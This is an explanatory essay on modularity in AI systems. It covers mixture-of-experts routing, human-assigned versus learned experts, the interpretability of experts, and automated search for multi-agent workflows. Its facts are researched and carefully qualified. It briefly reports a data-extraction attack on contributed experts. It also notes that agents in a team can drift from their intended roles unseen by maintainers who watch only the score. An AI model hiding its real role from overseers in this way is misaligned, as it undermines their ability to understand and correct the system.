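Worked solutions often don't show where one module ends and another begins. For example, if every solution that substitutes an expression does so at the same point, a model can't tell from the data whether substituting and choosing where to substitute are one module or two. Reinforcement learning can help because the model tries different routes and receives a reward for correct answers. A model that has identified the modules may still be unable to combine them in new ways. According to the proof, a new combination is guaranteed to work if training has included a compatible example of each local connection it needs.

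The researchers tested these ideas with 24 functions that change text and 10 ways of passing results between steps. They first trained a language model to copy three-step solutions, then tested it on unfamiliar four-step combinations.

| Further training | Accuracy on new four-step problems |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on three-step problems | 42.6% |

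In another experiment, Kong and colleagues left eight functions out of the reinforcement learning. Practising those functions separately did not restore performance on longer problems, but practising them in combination largely did. This fits the claim that a model has to learn the connections as well as the modules.

People defined the functions here, but they did not build a module for each one or specify which module a router should use. Training on well-chosen combinations was enough for the model to reuse much of what it had learned. It still failed on more than half of the four-step problems, and the accuracy scores don't show that the network has a separate part for each function. The proof also concerns what an ideal learner could infer from the full range of solutions, which no real training run provides.

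### Who knows the right division?

The winning system in the experiments by Mittal and colleagues had information that designers rarely have: how many rules there were, that the rules were separate, and which one had produced each example. The results favour human guidance when people know all this. The researchers didn't test an assignment that was only mostly right, so it is unclear how quickly the advantage disappears as people make mistakes.

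Partial knowledge can still be useful. Rosenbaum and colleagues used ordinary categories of objects as group labels, though nobody had shown that these were the best way to divide the network's work. But often several divisions look equally sensible. For a medical leaflet in Guaraní, people could choose a module by language, subject or type of document, and nothing in the leaflet marks one of these as correct.

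## Should people or training decide what each expert in a language model does?

Many of the largest language models are mixtures of experts, and training normally decides what each expert does. Researchers have also built models in which people assign each expert a subject, such as mathematics or news. These models allow a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches.

### How a layer chooses its experts

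A language model is a stack of layers, each of which has a feedforward network that processes every token separately after the attention step. A mixture of experts has n feedforward networks, the experts, where an ordinary model has one. For a token with internal state x, the router gives each expert i a score,

z<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub>·x,

where r<sub>i</sub> is a learned list of weights belonging to that expert. It turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one,

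p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>),

and keeps only the k experts with the highest probabilities. The layer's output is

y = Σ<sub>i in top k</sub> p<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(x),

where E<sub>i</sub>(x) is the output of expert i. Each layer has its own router and experts, so the seventh expert in one layer has no particular connection to the seventh in the next.

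A common version of the load-balancing loss, which developers add to prevent module collapse, is

L = n Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> P<sub>i</sub>,

where f<sub>i</sub> is the share of tokens that go to expert i and P<sub>i</sub> is the average probability that the router gives it. Suppose a layer has four experts and picks one per token. If it uses them evenly, L is 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. If one expert takes every token with near certainty, L is close to 4. Training minimizes the error in predicting the next token plus a small multiple of L.

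Developers adopted this design mainly because it saves computation, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back*. A model can store 14 billion weights and use only one billion of them for each token. Balancing also helps by spreading the work over the chips that hold the experts. Neither part of the loss rewards an expert for having a role people could name. Even an arbitrary division can be efficient, and earlier researchers got good results from an untrained router that assigned words to experts at random.

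### Experts with named subjects

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, started from Llama-2 7B, a general language model from Meta. They trained three copies independently, one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia, which avoided the constant communication between chips that slows joint training. They then combined the three copies and the original into one model, using their feedforward networks as four experts in each layer and averaging the remaining weights. Finally, they trained the combined model on all the data so that a router could learn to pick two experts for each token.

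Training on one subject had made the copies worse at others. The mathematics copy's score rose from 14.7% to 39.5% on grade-school word problems but fell from 58.5% to 37.1% on trivia questions. The combined model did at least as well as the original in every category the researchers tested.

The experts' names soon no longer described their work well, because the last stage of training let the router send tokens to any expert. Without load balancing, the router used the mathematics expert heavily and the code expert hardly at all. With load balancing, the code expert dominated for both code and mathematics. Balancing improved code scores and lowered mathematics scores, but the average score barely changed.

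In another test, Sukhbaatar and colleagues cut each expert into quarters and built four new experts, each with one quarter from every subject. The average score fell from 34.7 to 22.2. The router still picked only two experts per token, so each token now passed through half of every original network. The result mainly shows that a network trained whole works badly when only part of it is used, so it isn't strong evidence for dividing by subject. The researchers left open whether experts are better off specializing in subjects.

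*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) draws the boundaries by hand for a different reason, which is that it lets data owners, such as hospitals or publishers, contribute to a language model without handing over their data. Developers first train a public model and give every data owner a copy. The owner adds a second expert beside the public one in each layer and trains only the new expert and its router weights r<sub>i</sub> on the private data. Those router weights start as the average of vectors that a separate program computes from sample documents, so they already point towards the owner's subject. To combine the contributions, the developers simply collect the experts and their router weights.

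The owners train their experts separately, but the experts can be combined because each is trained to work with the same frozen model. That model in effect sets a common interface, though people can't read what passes across it. When the researchers left out this kind of training, the average score was 38.8, compared with 46.7 for the full method before any router tuning.

The researchers simulated seven private collections, including news, code and Reddit posts. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined one, a gain of 24%, although the paper's headline figure is 41%. An owner can also withdraw their data's influence by removing their expert, because nothing else in the model learned from that collection. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. This guarantee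 isn't possible when a model learns its own division from pooled data. Sharing an expert still exposes a little of the data. An attack recovered, almost word for word, 0.7% of the mathematics documents it tried, compared with 0.1% from a model that had not been trained on them.

Both papers also tested a mixture of experts whose experts trained together on all the subjects. The papers used different sets of tasks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

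| Comparison | Experts trained separately by subject | Experts trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-MiX, similar compute | 47.9 | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, same data | 47.9 | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo with four experts, same compute | 47.8 | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo with four experts, same data and twice the compute for the joint model | 47.8 | 51.5 |

At equal compute, subject experts had a small lead in both papers, at least partly because training them separately let them process about twice as much data. At equal data, only FlexOlmo fell behind. This may be because Branch-Train-MiX ends with joint training on all the data, which FlexOlmo has to avoid. Gaps of this size don't support Ngo's prediction about human-specified roles. But these models are small by current standards, and FlexOlmo's figures in the table come from only 100 questions per subtask.

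### A rule for half the tokens

The human assignment in the experiments by Mittal and colleagues was completely correct, but researchers at Amazon tested one that was only mostly correct. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages, chosen because their scripts differ. Each expert layer had 32 experts and used four per token, so every language could have its own group of four.

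The researchers varied how many tokens had to follow this rule. Predictions were worst when every token went to its language's group, and better when training decided everything. They were best when the rule applied to about half the tokens, those that a separate classifier could most confidently assign to one language, and the router placed the rest. Digits, punctuation and many names appear in all eight languages, so routing them by language is arbitrary even when the article's language is known.

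Falke and colleagues also showed that load balancing can prevent specialization. Suppose the training program checks the balance within a single Korean article. If the router sends the whole article to the four Korean experts, the other 28 are idle and the loss goes up, so the router learns to scatter Korean over all the experts. If the program instead checks the balance over 64 articles in different languages, the Korean group can handle all the Korean and the overall load is still even. The number of articles mattered more than the choice among four balancing methods. The researchers confirmed the effect in a model with 9.6 billion weights, trained on ordinary text. Checking the balance over more texts improved the model's predictions, even though the experts were equally busy in each version.

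### One pool of experts for each document

Few collections of training text divide as neatly as eight scripts. EMO, a model from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Allen Institute for AI, needs no subject labels because the words in one document usually concern the same subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained it by giving each document a limited pool of experts and making all the document's tokens choose from that pool.

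The router first computes its usual probabilities p<sub>t,i</sub> for every token t and expert i. It averages them over the T tokens of the document,

p̄<sub>i</sub> = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> p<sub>t,i</sub>,

and the d experts with the highest averages form the pool. The router then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to one, and picks the top k for each token as before.

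Suppose a layer has five experts, each token uses two, and the pool has room for three. A biology document contains the words "the enzyme binds".

| Token | Probabilities for experts 1 to 5 | Standard choice | Choice from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30 | 4 and 5 | 3 and 1 |
| enzyme | 0.45, 0.33, 0.12, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| binds | 0.35, 0.25, 0.30, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
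| Average | 0.30, 0.21, 0.19, 0.17, 0.13 | | Pool: 1, 2 and 3 |

A standard router uses all five experts for three words, because "the" goes to experts that handle common words. In EMO, experts 4 and 5 are outside the pool. The remaining probabilities for "the" add up to 0.30, so expert 3 gets 0.15/0.30 = 0.50 and expert 1 gets 0.33. Over many documents, experts 1 to 3 learn to handle biology together with the ordinary words around it. Someone who only needs biology can then discard experts 4 and 5.

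The size of the pool has to vary during training. In a shorter test run, the researchers fixed it at 32 of 128 experts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, that model scored 36.6% with 32 experts available but only 33.6% with all 128. When they drew a new pool size at random for each document, the model scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128.

EMO also needs to balance load over many documents. Balancing over only a few would push each document's tokens towards experts that its pool excludes, and the researchers found that this made training unstable. Over many documents, different pools can share the load.

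The final model has 14 billion weights, uses one billion of them for each token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard mixture of experts on the same data.

| Test suite | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
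| Grade-school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min describe the two models as matching, but EMO scored slightly lower on four of the five suites. When both were trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO scored lower on all five, so it probably does perform slightly worse. This is possibly because each group of experts has to learn common words separately, although EMO also has one shared expert that processes every token.

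EMO lost much less accuracy than the standard model when the researchers kept only the experts most relevant to a subject. With 25% of the experts, EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point and the standard model's by about 10. With 12.5%, the drops were about 3 and 15 points. The researchers needed only a handful of example questions to find the right experts. A 32-expert subset of EMO also matched or beat a 32-expert model trained from scratch, so the subsets are useful where memory is limited.

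These averages leave out the exams' "other" category, a mixture of unrelated subjects on which EMO's subsets did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min reasonably take this as a sign that the abilities are localized. It also means that a user has to know in advance what the questions will be about.

The pool rule works best when used from the start of training. When the researchers applied it to a standard model only in a final stage of 50 billion tokens, a subset of eight experts scored 32.1% on MMLU, compared with 36.1% for EMO. They also trained 32 of EMO's experts further, separately from the rest, and put them back. The whole model improved, but less than the 32 experts had on their own.

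The EMO paper calls the approach of Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo naive because it needs subject labels and fixes the subjects in advance. But the paper doesn't compare EMO with either system. Its results show that a learned division can produce usable groups of experts with few drawbacks, but not that these groups are better than ones people name. People also had some influence on EMO's division by deciding where each document begins and ends. For example, a long web page about both cooking and tax gets one pool of experts.

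### Topics, word types or something narrower?

EMO's pools would be unnecessary if standard experts already specialized by topic, but researchers have disagreed for years about whether they do. The developers of several models reported that texts on different subjects use different experts, while Mixtral's developers found no obvious pattern by topic in their early open mixture of experts.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how models route text. According to *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), earlier work found that experts often pick up shallow grammatical features when the router decides token by token, but tend to specialize in subjects when it makes one decision for a whole passage. EMO's results fit this pattern. When Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, the groups in the standard model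 corresponded to prepositions, proper names or definite articles, while those in EMO corresponded to health, US politics or film and music reviews.

However, standard experts can specialize partly by subject. *What Gets Activated* (2026) identified experts associated with mathematics and changed how much weight the router gave them. One DeepSeek model answered 86.8% of mathematics questions correctly with the weights raised and 81.3% with them lowered. The experts therefore contributed to the answers, though this doesn't show that they did only mathematics.

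Herbst and colleagues proposed that both sides describe experts too broadly. They had a language model write a description of each expert from passages where that expert strongly affected the output. They found that the experts' roles were narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas. An expert like that may be active only in technical documents even though its role is unrelated to their topic.

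Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that the router's scores are a linear function of a token's internal state, so two tokens with similar states must get similar scores. The router can also send tokens with very different states to the same experts. They argue that the pattern of specialization therefore comes from how the whole network represents text, and that explaining an expert is at least as hard as explaining those representations.

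They tested this on solutions that 60 reasoning models had written for 30 competition mathematics problems. They ran the solutions through three mixtures of experts and recorded the experts used most for each solution. Two solutions to the same problem by different reasoning models shared only about 60% of these experts, no more than two solutions by the same reasoning model to different problems. Style, length and method apparently affected the choice of experts as much as the mathematical content did.

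In another test, the researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. In the late layers, the model used almost identical experts while reading the two texts, and its choices differed only as it wrote its answers. The late layers may be preparing the first words of a reply, which are much the same for any prompt. Anyone who judges experts only by the prompts they handle would miss the differences that appear during writing.

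### Preprocessor commands and spices

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that an expert usually has many unrelated specialities. Text contains far more fine-grained subjects and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. If one expert handled all of medicine, its signals for diseases and anatomy could interfere, because the two often appear together. Medical conditions and electronic components seldom do, so one expert can handle both with little confusion. Load balancing over small batches adds to this mixing by spreading each subject over many experts.

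To test the idea, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's internal state into a short list of active features that tend to have recognizable meanings. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and sorted them into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered one topic, its features would fall into a single group, while random features would fall into about 17. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the smaller OLMoE. The experts therefore had some thematic coherence but were closer to random collections than to single topics. For example, one expert responded both to preprocessor commands in the programming language C and to spices and herbs.

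RouterInterp turns these features into a written description of each expert. A second language model uses the description to predict which passages the expert will process. The researchers scored these predictions with F1, which penalizes false alarms and misses and equals 1 when every prediction is right.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Words the expert most often processes | 0.30 | 0.34 |
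| Passages where the expert most affects the output (the method of Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Always predicting "yes" would score 0.26, so word lists add very little. RouterInterp does much better, but its descriptions still miss much of the routing. Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but half of their test passages were positive, so always predicting "yes" would have scored 0.67. They also chose passages from those where the expert was most active. A narrow description such as "closes LaTeX brackets" can fit an expert's strongest responses but omit most of what it usually does. Lasy and colleagues tested only two models, and their method depends on how well the autoencoders reproduce each model's internal state.

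### Specialized neurons in mixed experts

If an expert contains several specialities, the clearer divisions may lie inside it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for them in six models. For each kind of text, they scored neuron i in expert e by

I = ‖w<sub>i</sub>‖ √( Σ<sub>t</sub> [p<sub>e</sub>(t) a<sub>i</sub>(t)]² ),

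where a<sub>i</sub>(t) is the neuron's activity for token t, p<sub>e</sub>(t) is the weight the router gives its expert, and ‖w<sub>i</sub>‖ is the size of the neuron's outgoing connections. A neuron scores highly if it is active, has strong connections and belongs to an expert that the router uses.

The researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for areas such as mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. The selections from two separate samples of text in the same area overlapped by 58–74%, compared with 15–24% for samples from different areas and about 6% for random selections. The overlap within an area was much greater than sharing the same experts would explain, because many of the same neurons inside those experts were selected too. Disabling an area's top neurons confirmed that the models relied on them.

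These findings help explain why both sides of the dispute had evidence. For each area, between 13% and 23% of the experts held an unusually large share of the neurons that mattered only to that area. Together, these experts held 66–83% of those neurons, and the router sent them more of that area's text. A researcher who measures routing by subject will therefore find real differences between experts. But the same experts also contain neurons for other areas, so few of them look like specialists. Words common to all areas explain some of the overlap between areas, as the token account predicts. But when Zhou and colleagues compared only words the areas shared, most of the difference between areas remained.

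The top neurons varied with question format as well as subject. Multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks on the same content shared only 35% of their top neurons, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. Part of what looks like a medicine module may therefore be specialized for answering exam questions.

### What an expert's boundary reveals

The boundaries between experts show exactly which weights processed a token, which is enough to plan memory and computing. If people also control the data each expert is trained on, as in FlexOlmo, the boundaries also show where an expert's knowledge came from. A hospital can then withdraw its expert without knowing how any neuron in it works. A developer may not be able to confine a dangerous ability to chosen weights in the same way, because the model may learn it from several data sources.

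An expert's boundary doesn't reveal what the expert computes, and that function can change while routing stays stable. Zhou and colleagues compared successive saved versions of OLMoE during its main training. The ranking of experts by importance hardly changed between versions (a correlation of 0.99), while the ranking of neurons changed more (0.94). Over the whole of that training, the neuron correlation fell to 0.34. Neurons kept changing in importance even between versions where the router moved at most 5% of its load. Someone who described the experts early in training could see the same routing later and wrongly assume that the descriptions still applied.

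Removing whole experts isn't always the best way to shrink a finished model. When a quarter of GLM-4.7-Flash's capacity was cut, removing individual neurons chosen from across all experts gave an average score of 71.9, compared with 69.0 for removing whole experts. But when half of Qwen3's capacity was cut, removing whole experts did better, scoring 60.8 compared with 52.7 for the better of two ways of choosing neurons.

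For most language models, the evidence favours letting training assign most of the roles. People can help by setting limits, such as restricting each document to one pool of experts or fixing a rule for tokens that clearly belong to one language. They have a stronger reason to choose an expert's data in advance when ownership or permission matters more than a few points of accuracy. In either case, an expert's name and the words most often routed to it are weak evidence of what it does. A developer who wants to rely on a group of experts has to test the model with and without them on the kind of text they will handle, and repeat the test after any further training.

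## Can automated search design a team of AI agents better than people can?

In an agent workflow, the modules are calls to a language model, and the interfaces are the messages they exchange, usually text. A workflow for school math problems might use three calls that each solve the problem, a fourth that picks the best solution, and a fifth that checks the arithmetic by running a short program. People designed most of these workflows by hand until about 2024, when researchers began to let language models design them.

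Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, treat the design as a search. Each call has a model, a prompt, an output format and a temperature, which controls how random the output is. Ordinary computer code sets the order of the calls, with loops and conditions where needed. If S is the set of workflows that someone could build this way, T is the task, and G(W, T) is the score of workflow W on that task, the aim is to find

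W* = argmax<sub>W ∈ S</sub> G(W, T).

Gradient descent can't adjust a program, so the search has to propose whole designs and test them.

### An archive of agents

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), cited Sutton's Bitter Lesson and expected learned designs to replace handmade ones here too. In their method a "meta agent", which is itself a language model, writes new agents as Python programs:

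1. The archive starts with agents that people designed, such as one that reasons step by step and one that criticizes and revises its own answer.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new idea and writes the code for it. It then reviews the draft twice to check that the idea is new.
3. The new agent answers a set of validation questions. If the code fails, the meta agent has up to five attempts to repair it.
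4. The agent joins the archive with its score, and the loop starts again.

GPT-4 designed the systems and GPT-3.5 ran the agents. After 30 rounds of search, the best design scored 79.4 on reading comprehension, compared with 65.8 for the best human design. On mathematics, it scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0%. The leads on general knowledge and science were three or four points, within the margins of error.

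Hu and colleagues credited the archive, because later agents combined ideas from earlier ones. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested that explanation by varying which earlier designs the meta agent received. The chosen agents averaged 52.2 on four benchmarks when the meta agent received every earlier design, 55.9 when it received only the seven starting agents, and 55.2 when it received the seven best agents so far. The best starting agents averaged 49.0. Search therefore helped, but much of the benefit seems to have come from making many attempts and keeping the best.

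### A tree of small edits

AFlow's developers narrowed the search by fixing the model, temperature and output format, and by supplying building blocks called operators. One operator generates several answers and chooses among them, another reviews and revises an answer, and another runs code against tests. The search varies the prompts and the code that connects the operators.

It starts from a nearly blank workflow and builds a tree in which every node is a complete workflow. In each round it picks an existing workflow, has a language model make one change, runs the result five times on validation problems, and records whether the change helped. The chance of picking workflow i, with score s<sub>i</sub>, is

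P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) exp(α(s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>max</sub>)) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(α(s<sub>j</sub> − s<sub>max</sub>)),

where n is the number of candidates, λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. If three candidates score 90, 85 and 80 in percentage points, their chances are about 76%, 16% and 8%. The search mostly improves its best design but sometimes goes back to a weaker one that might lead further.

On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell when one round added a reviewer that changed answers without reasoning about them, and again when another round rephrased each problem with too much attention to discounts. The tree recorded both failures so that later rounds could avoid them.

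Across six benchmarks, the workflows found by the search averaged 80.3, against 76.0 for the best human design, which takes a vote among five answers. Without any operators, the search still reached 93.1% on the school problems, just above the best human design at 92.8%, and produced a form of voting without being given one. On programming tasks, it produced workflows that write and run tests, which people were already doing.

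### What happened to the lead

These gains are now history, since both papers used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer systems have extended the search or dropped it.

*AgentFactory* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the search choose and fine-tune the models as well as arrange them. It averaged 9.1 points more than AFlow on eight benchmarks with a small Llama model, and 5.4 more in the setting based on GPT-4o-mini. Part of this gain comes from training, because the fine-tuning data included the benchmarks' own training sets. On a finance exam, four rounds of workflow changes raised accuracy from 62.3% to 66.7%, and the first round of fine-tuning then raised it to 72.5%.

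In the same experiments, workflow search alone did only slightly better than a human design. With GPT-4o-mini, AFlow averaged 78.5, while Reflexion, a human design in which an agent reflects on its failed attempts, averaged 77.4. On the medical and finance exams, their scores were within half a point of each other. Dividing the work better can't supply medical knowledge that none of the agents has.

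*AgentCo-Op* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) assembles a workflow without automated search. It retrieves suitable skills, tools and existing agents from a library, defines the format of the data passed between them, and repairs only the part that fails during a run. Shen, Cheng and colleagues compared it with earlier designs on AFlow's six benchmarks, using GPT-4o-mini to do the tasks.

| Design | Origin | Average score |
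|---|---|---|
| One direct call | People | 72.8 |
| Vote among five answers | People | 76.0 |
| Debate between agents | People | 76.3 |
| ADAS | Search | 67.2 |
| AFlow, as first published | Search | 80.3 |
| AFlow, rerun with GPT-4o-mini also as the designer | Search | 74.3 |
| AgentCo-Op | Assembled from a library | 80.6 |

The rerun of AFlow did worse than a simple vote. The original search used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as its designer, which may explain much of the drop. In AgentFactory's tests, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini as the designer lowered the average from 68.7 to 58.0. The rerun is also uncertain because Shen and colleagues report AFlow's score on one question-answering benchmark as 71.4 in one place and 20.0 in another.

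These results do not support Ngo's prediction that human-specified roles would be very uncompetitive. On these benchmarks, the best human design scores a few points below a good search but beats a weak one.

### The human share of an automated design

People still choose the tasks, the scoring and usually the building blocks, called operators. In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of 77 works, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) conclude that the quality of the operators often matters as much as the search algorithm. If most candidate workflows are broken or make no sense, even a good search wastes its budget. *A²Flow* (2025) automates the choice of operators too. It extracts them from worked demonstrations that people supply, groups similar ones and refines them before the search begins.

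Scoring is harder to automate. Shen and colleagues built AgentCo-Op partly for genomics, where the same list of genes can support several reasonable interpretations and no single score can rank them. In one case the system connected two independently developed agents: one compared groups of heart cells and found 53 genes that were more active in one group, and the other interpreted the list. The boundary between the agents came from the existing software, and experts still have to judge the conclusion.

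A search normally discards nearly every design it tries, but Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept every design from their searches in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*. They ran AFlow's search on 26 kinds of logic puzzle, with six human-made communication patterns as operators, and collected 28,568 working designs. A second program looked for features of the designs that predicted their scores, and the researchers checked the candidate features on searches withheld from the program. They studied in detail the 13 kinds of puzzle where scores were predictable.

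| Feature of the workflow | Typical difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starts with isolated workers whose answers one call combines | −4.5 points |
| Workers take turns adding to a shared document | +13.5 points |
| Prompts are longer than the median | +11.8 points |

So the wording of the prompts mattered about as much as the arrangement of the agents. Features of the arrangement alone explained 52% of the variation in scores, and adding features of the prompts raised this to 64%. These are correlations among designs the search happened to produce, and Cadet and colleagues don't claim that length itself improves a prompt. Workflows with a shared document also cost about twice as much as those with isolated workers or debates.

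Their best teams did far better than a single call to a stronger model. On a navigation puzzle, teams of small models averaged 89%, while one call to GPT-5.4 was right 10% of the time. But a team could make up to 20 calls, so the gap reflects extra computing as well as teamwork.

### One agent with the same budget

A fair comparison for a team of agents is a single agent that uses the same amount of compute. The simplest way to use that compute is self-consistency, which means having the agent answer the same question several times independently and taking the most common answer.

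The difference in cost is easy to underestimate. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on each agent reads the others' latest messages. If r is the share of an ordinary call's tokens that the model writes and doesn't read, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows that the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent attempts. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that is 10 + 10 = 20 attempts. A comparison with one attempt, or even with five, gives the debate a large head start.

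Teams of agents often do worse than a single agent that uses repeated sampling or a matched budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found that teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than such agents. Teams had the lower average in eight of the studies and the higher average in one. Of 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt, 53 no longer showed an advantage against repeated sampling. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a five-agent debate 71.5%, and a vote among five answers 74.7%. The vote used the answers the debaters gave before the debate, so in that study the discussion used more compute and lowered accuracy.

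A simple model suggests why. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round of discussion, a the chance that discussion corrects a wrong agent, and b the chance that it misleads a right one. The round changes the share by

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. Agents that are right half the time improve by 10 points, while agents that are right 90% of the time get worse by 6. The model assumes that a and b don't depend on how many other agents are right, which is unrealistic for a group under pressure to agree.

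The threshold helps to reconcile the studies. Cadet and colleagues found that letting workers build on one another's results worked better than isolating them, but average accuracy on their puzzles was only about 20%, and voting helps little when most attempts are wrong. *PACE* also cites work by Kim and colleagues on tasks that need tools, where the benefit of a team levelled off once a single agent was right about 45% of the time. If this pattern holds, a team designed for today's model may be unnecessary once a more accurate model is available.

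When every agent receives the same prompt, discussion among them adds computation but no evidence that the prompt lacked. Tran and Kiela (2026) make this argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* for questions that require several linked facts. They gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens, in three families of models, and found that single agents matched or beat teams. Their theory predicts that teams become competitive when one agent makes poor use of a long context, since each team member has less to read.

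A team has a clearer purpose when its members hold different evidence, but they still have to use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debating agents that each saw only part of the facts. They did worse than a control group that received mismatched messages, and worse than random guessing among four answers. The test used only one open-weight model, and stronger ones may share evidence better. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) argues, against the general trend, that teams can be the more efficient way to use a compute budget.

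Common benchmarks may understate the value of teams. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) points out that researchers mostly test workflows on single mathematics questions, short programs and quick factual answers, which one agent can handle. These tests are fair evidence that teams are unnecessary for that kind of work, but they reveal little about projects that are too large for one context or need several incompatible tools.

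Even a useful sequence of roles doesn't require several agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes a search, based on AFlow's, that looks for workflows a single agent can carry out and penalizes cost.

### Orchestrators that learn when to divide

AFlow and ADAS produce one workflow for a whole class of tasks. A trained orchestrator instead writes or chooses a workflow for each question, much as a router chooses experts for each token. Yue and colleagues describe several orchestrators trained by reinforcement learning. FlowReasoner assembles a new workflow for each question from a library of operators, and its reward depends on performance and cost. AgentConductor writes a plan of which agents to use and how they connect, then runs and rewrites it until the result passes its tests or the budget runs out.

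A reward that includes cost could solve part of the problem with teams, because an orchestrator can learn to give an easy question to one agent and save the others for hard ones. But when the reward depends only on the final answer, it is hard to know which part to credit, as with the two handwritten digits. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* cites an experiment in which researchers trained several agents together on single mathematics questions, and one agent came to do nearly all the work. This is module collapse among agents, though it may be the right solution for questions that one agent can answer.

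### Lucky designs and search bills

A search that tries dozens of workflows and keeps the highest scorer tends to pick one that scored well partly by luck. In experiments by El and colleagues, the best agents on a general-knowledge benchmark scored about 76% on the questions used in the search but 66–68% on new ones. That was still better than the best starting agent, which scored 62.8%. On graduate-level science, agents from the evolutionary version of the search fell from 33.8% to 28.5% on new questions, below the starting agent's 30.0%. Testing on new questions from the same benchmark is also lenient, since real users ask about other things.

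A searched design also has to save enough money to cover the cost of the search. Suppose a human design costs 1 cent per question and is right 50% of the time, so each correct answer costs 2 cents. A searched design costs 1.1 cents per question and is right 60% of the time, so each correct answer costs 1.83 cents. If the search cost $44, about what one AFlow run cost in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), the searched design would break even after 44,000 questions. If the searched design cost 1.3 cents per question, it would never break even.

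El and colleagues used real costs to calculate when searched agents break even with human-designed ones. On two of four benchmarks this took about 15,000 questions, and on the other two it never happened. The calculation treats the human designs as free, which is reasonable for published methods but not for a company that would have to pay someone to invent one. Search can also save money by making a cheaper model good enough. On some tasks, AFlow's workflows let smaller models beat GPT-4o at under 5% of its running cost.

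### When the model changes

A workflow found with one model often helps another, but by less. On a set of programming problems, the workflow that AFlow found for GPT-4o-mini beat the best human design by 3.1 points on that model and by 1.5 points, or about two problems, on the stronger GPT-4o. A workflow found for DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8% on GPT-4o-mini, below the 91.6% scored by a simple vote. In the ADAS experiments on visual puzzles, the agent that did best with GPT-3.5 used elaborate feedback from simulated experts. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, that agent scored 38.7%, slightly below a human design, while a simpler agent from the same search scored 48.3%.

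Someone therefore has to revisit the design whenever the model changes, which is easier if they can read it. Both methods produce ordinary code and prompts, an advantage over a learned router's weights because engineers can see what each call does, delete one and check whether the score falls. The labels are less reliable. For example, the meta agent in ADAS gave the name "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop" to an agent found for a text-only mathematics benchmark.

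Prompts also describe only what each agent is supposed to do. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* cites evidence that a team's final answers can stay accurate even after its agents stop interacting as intended. A maintainer who watches only the score would miss this, and might later replace a "checker" without realizing that it had long been solving the problems itself.

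## What is lost when AI components must communicate in words?

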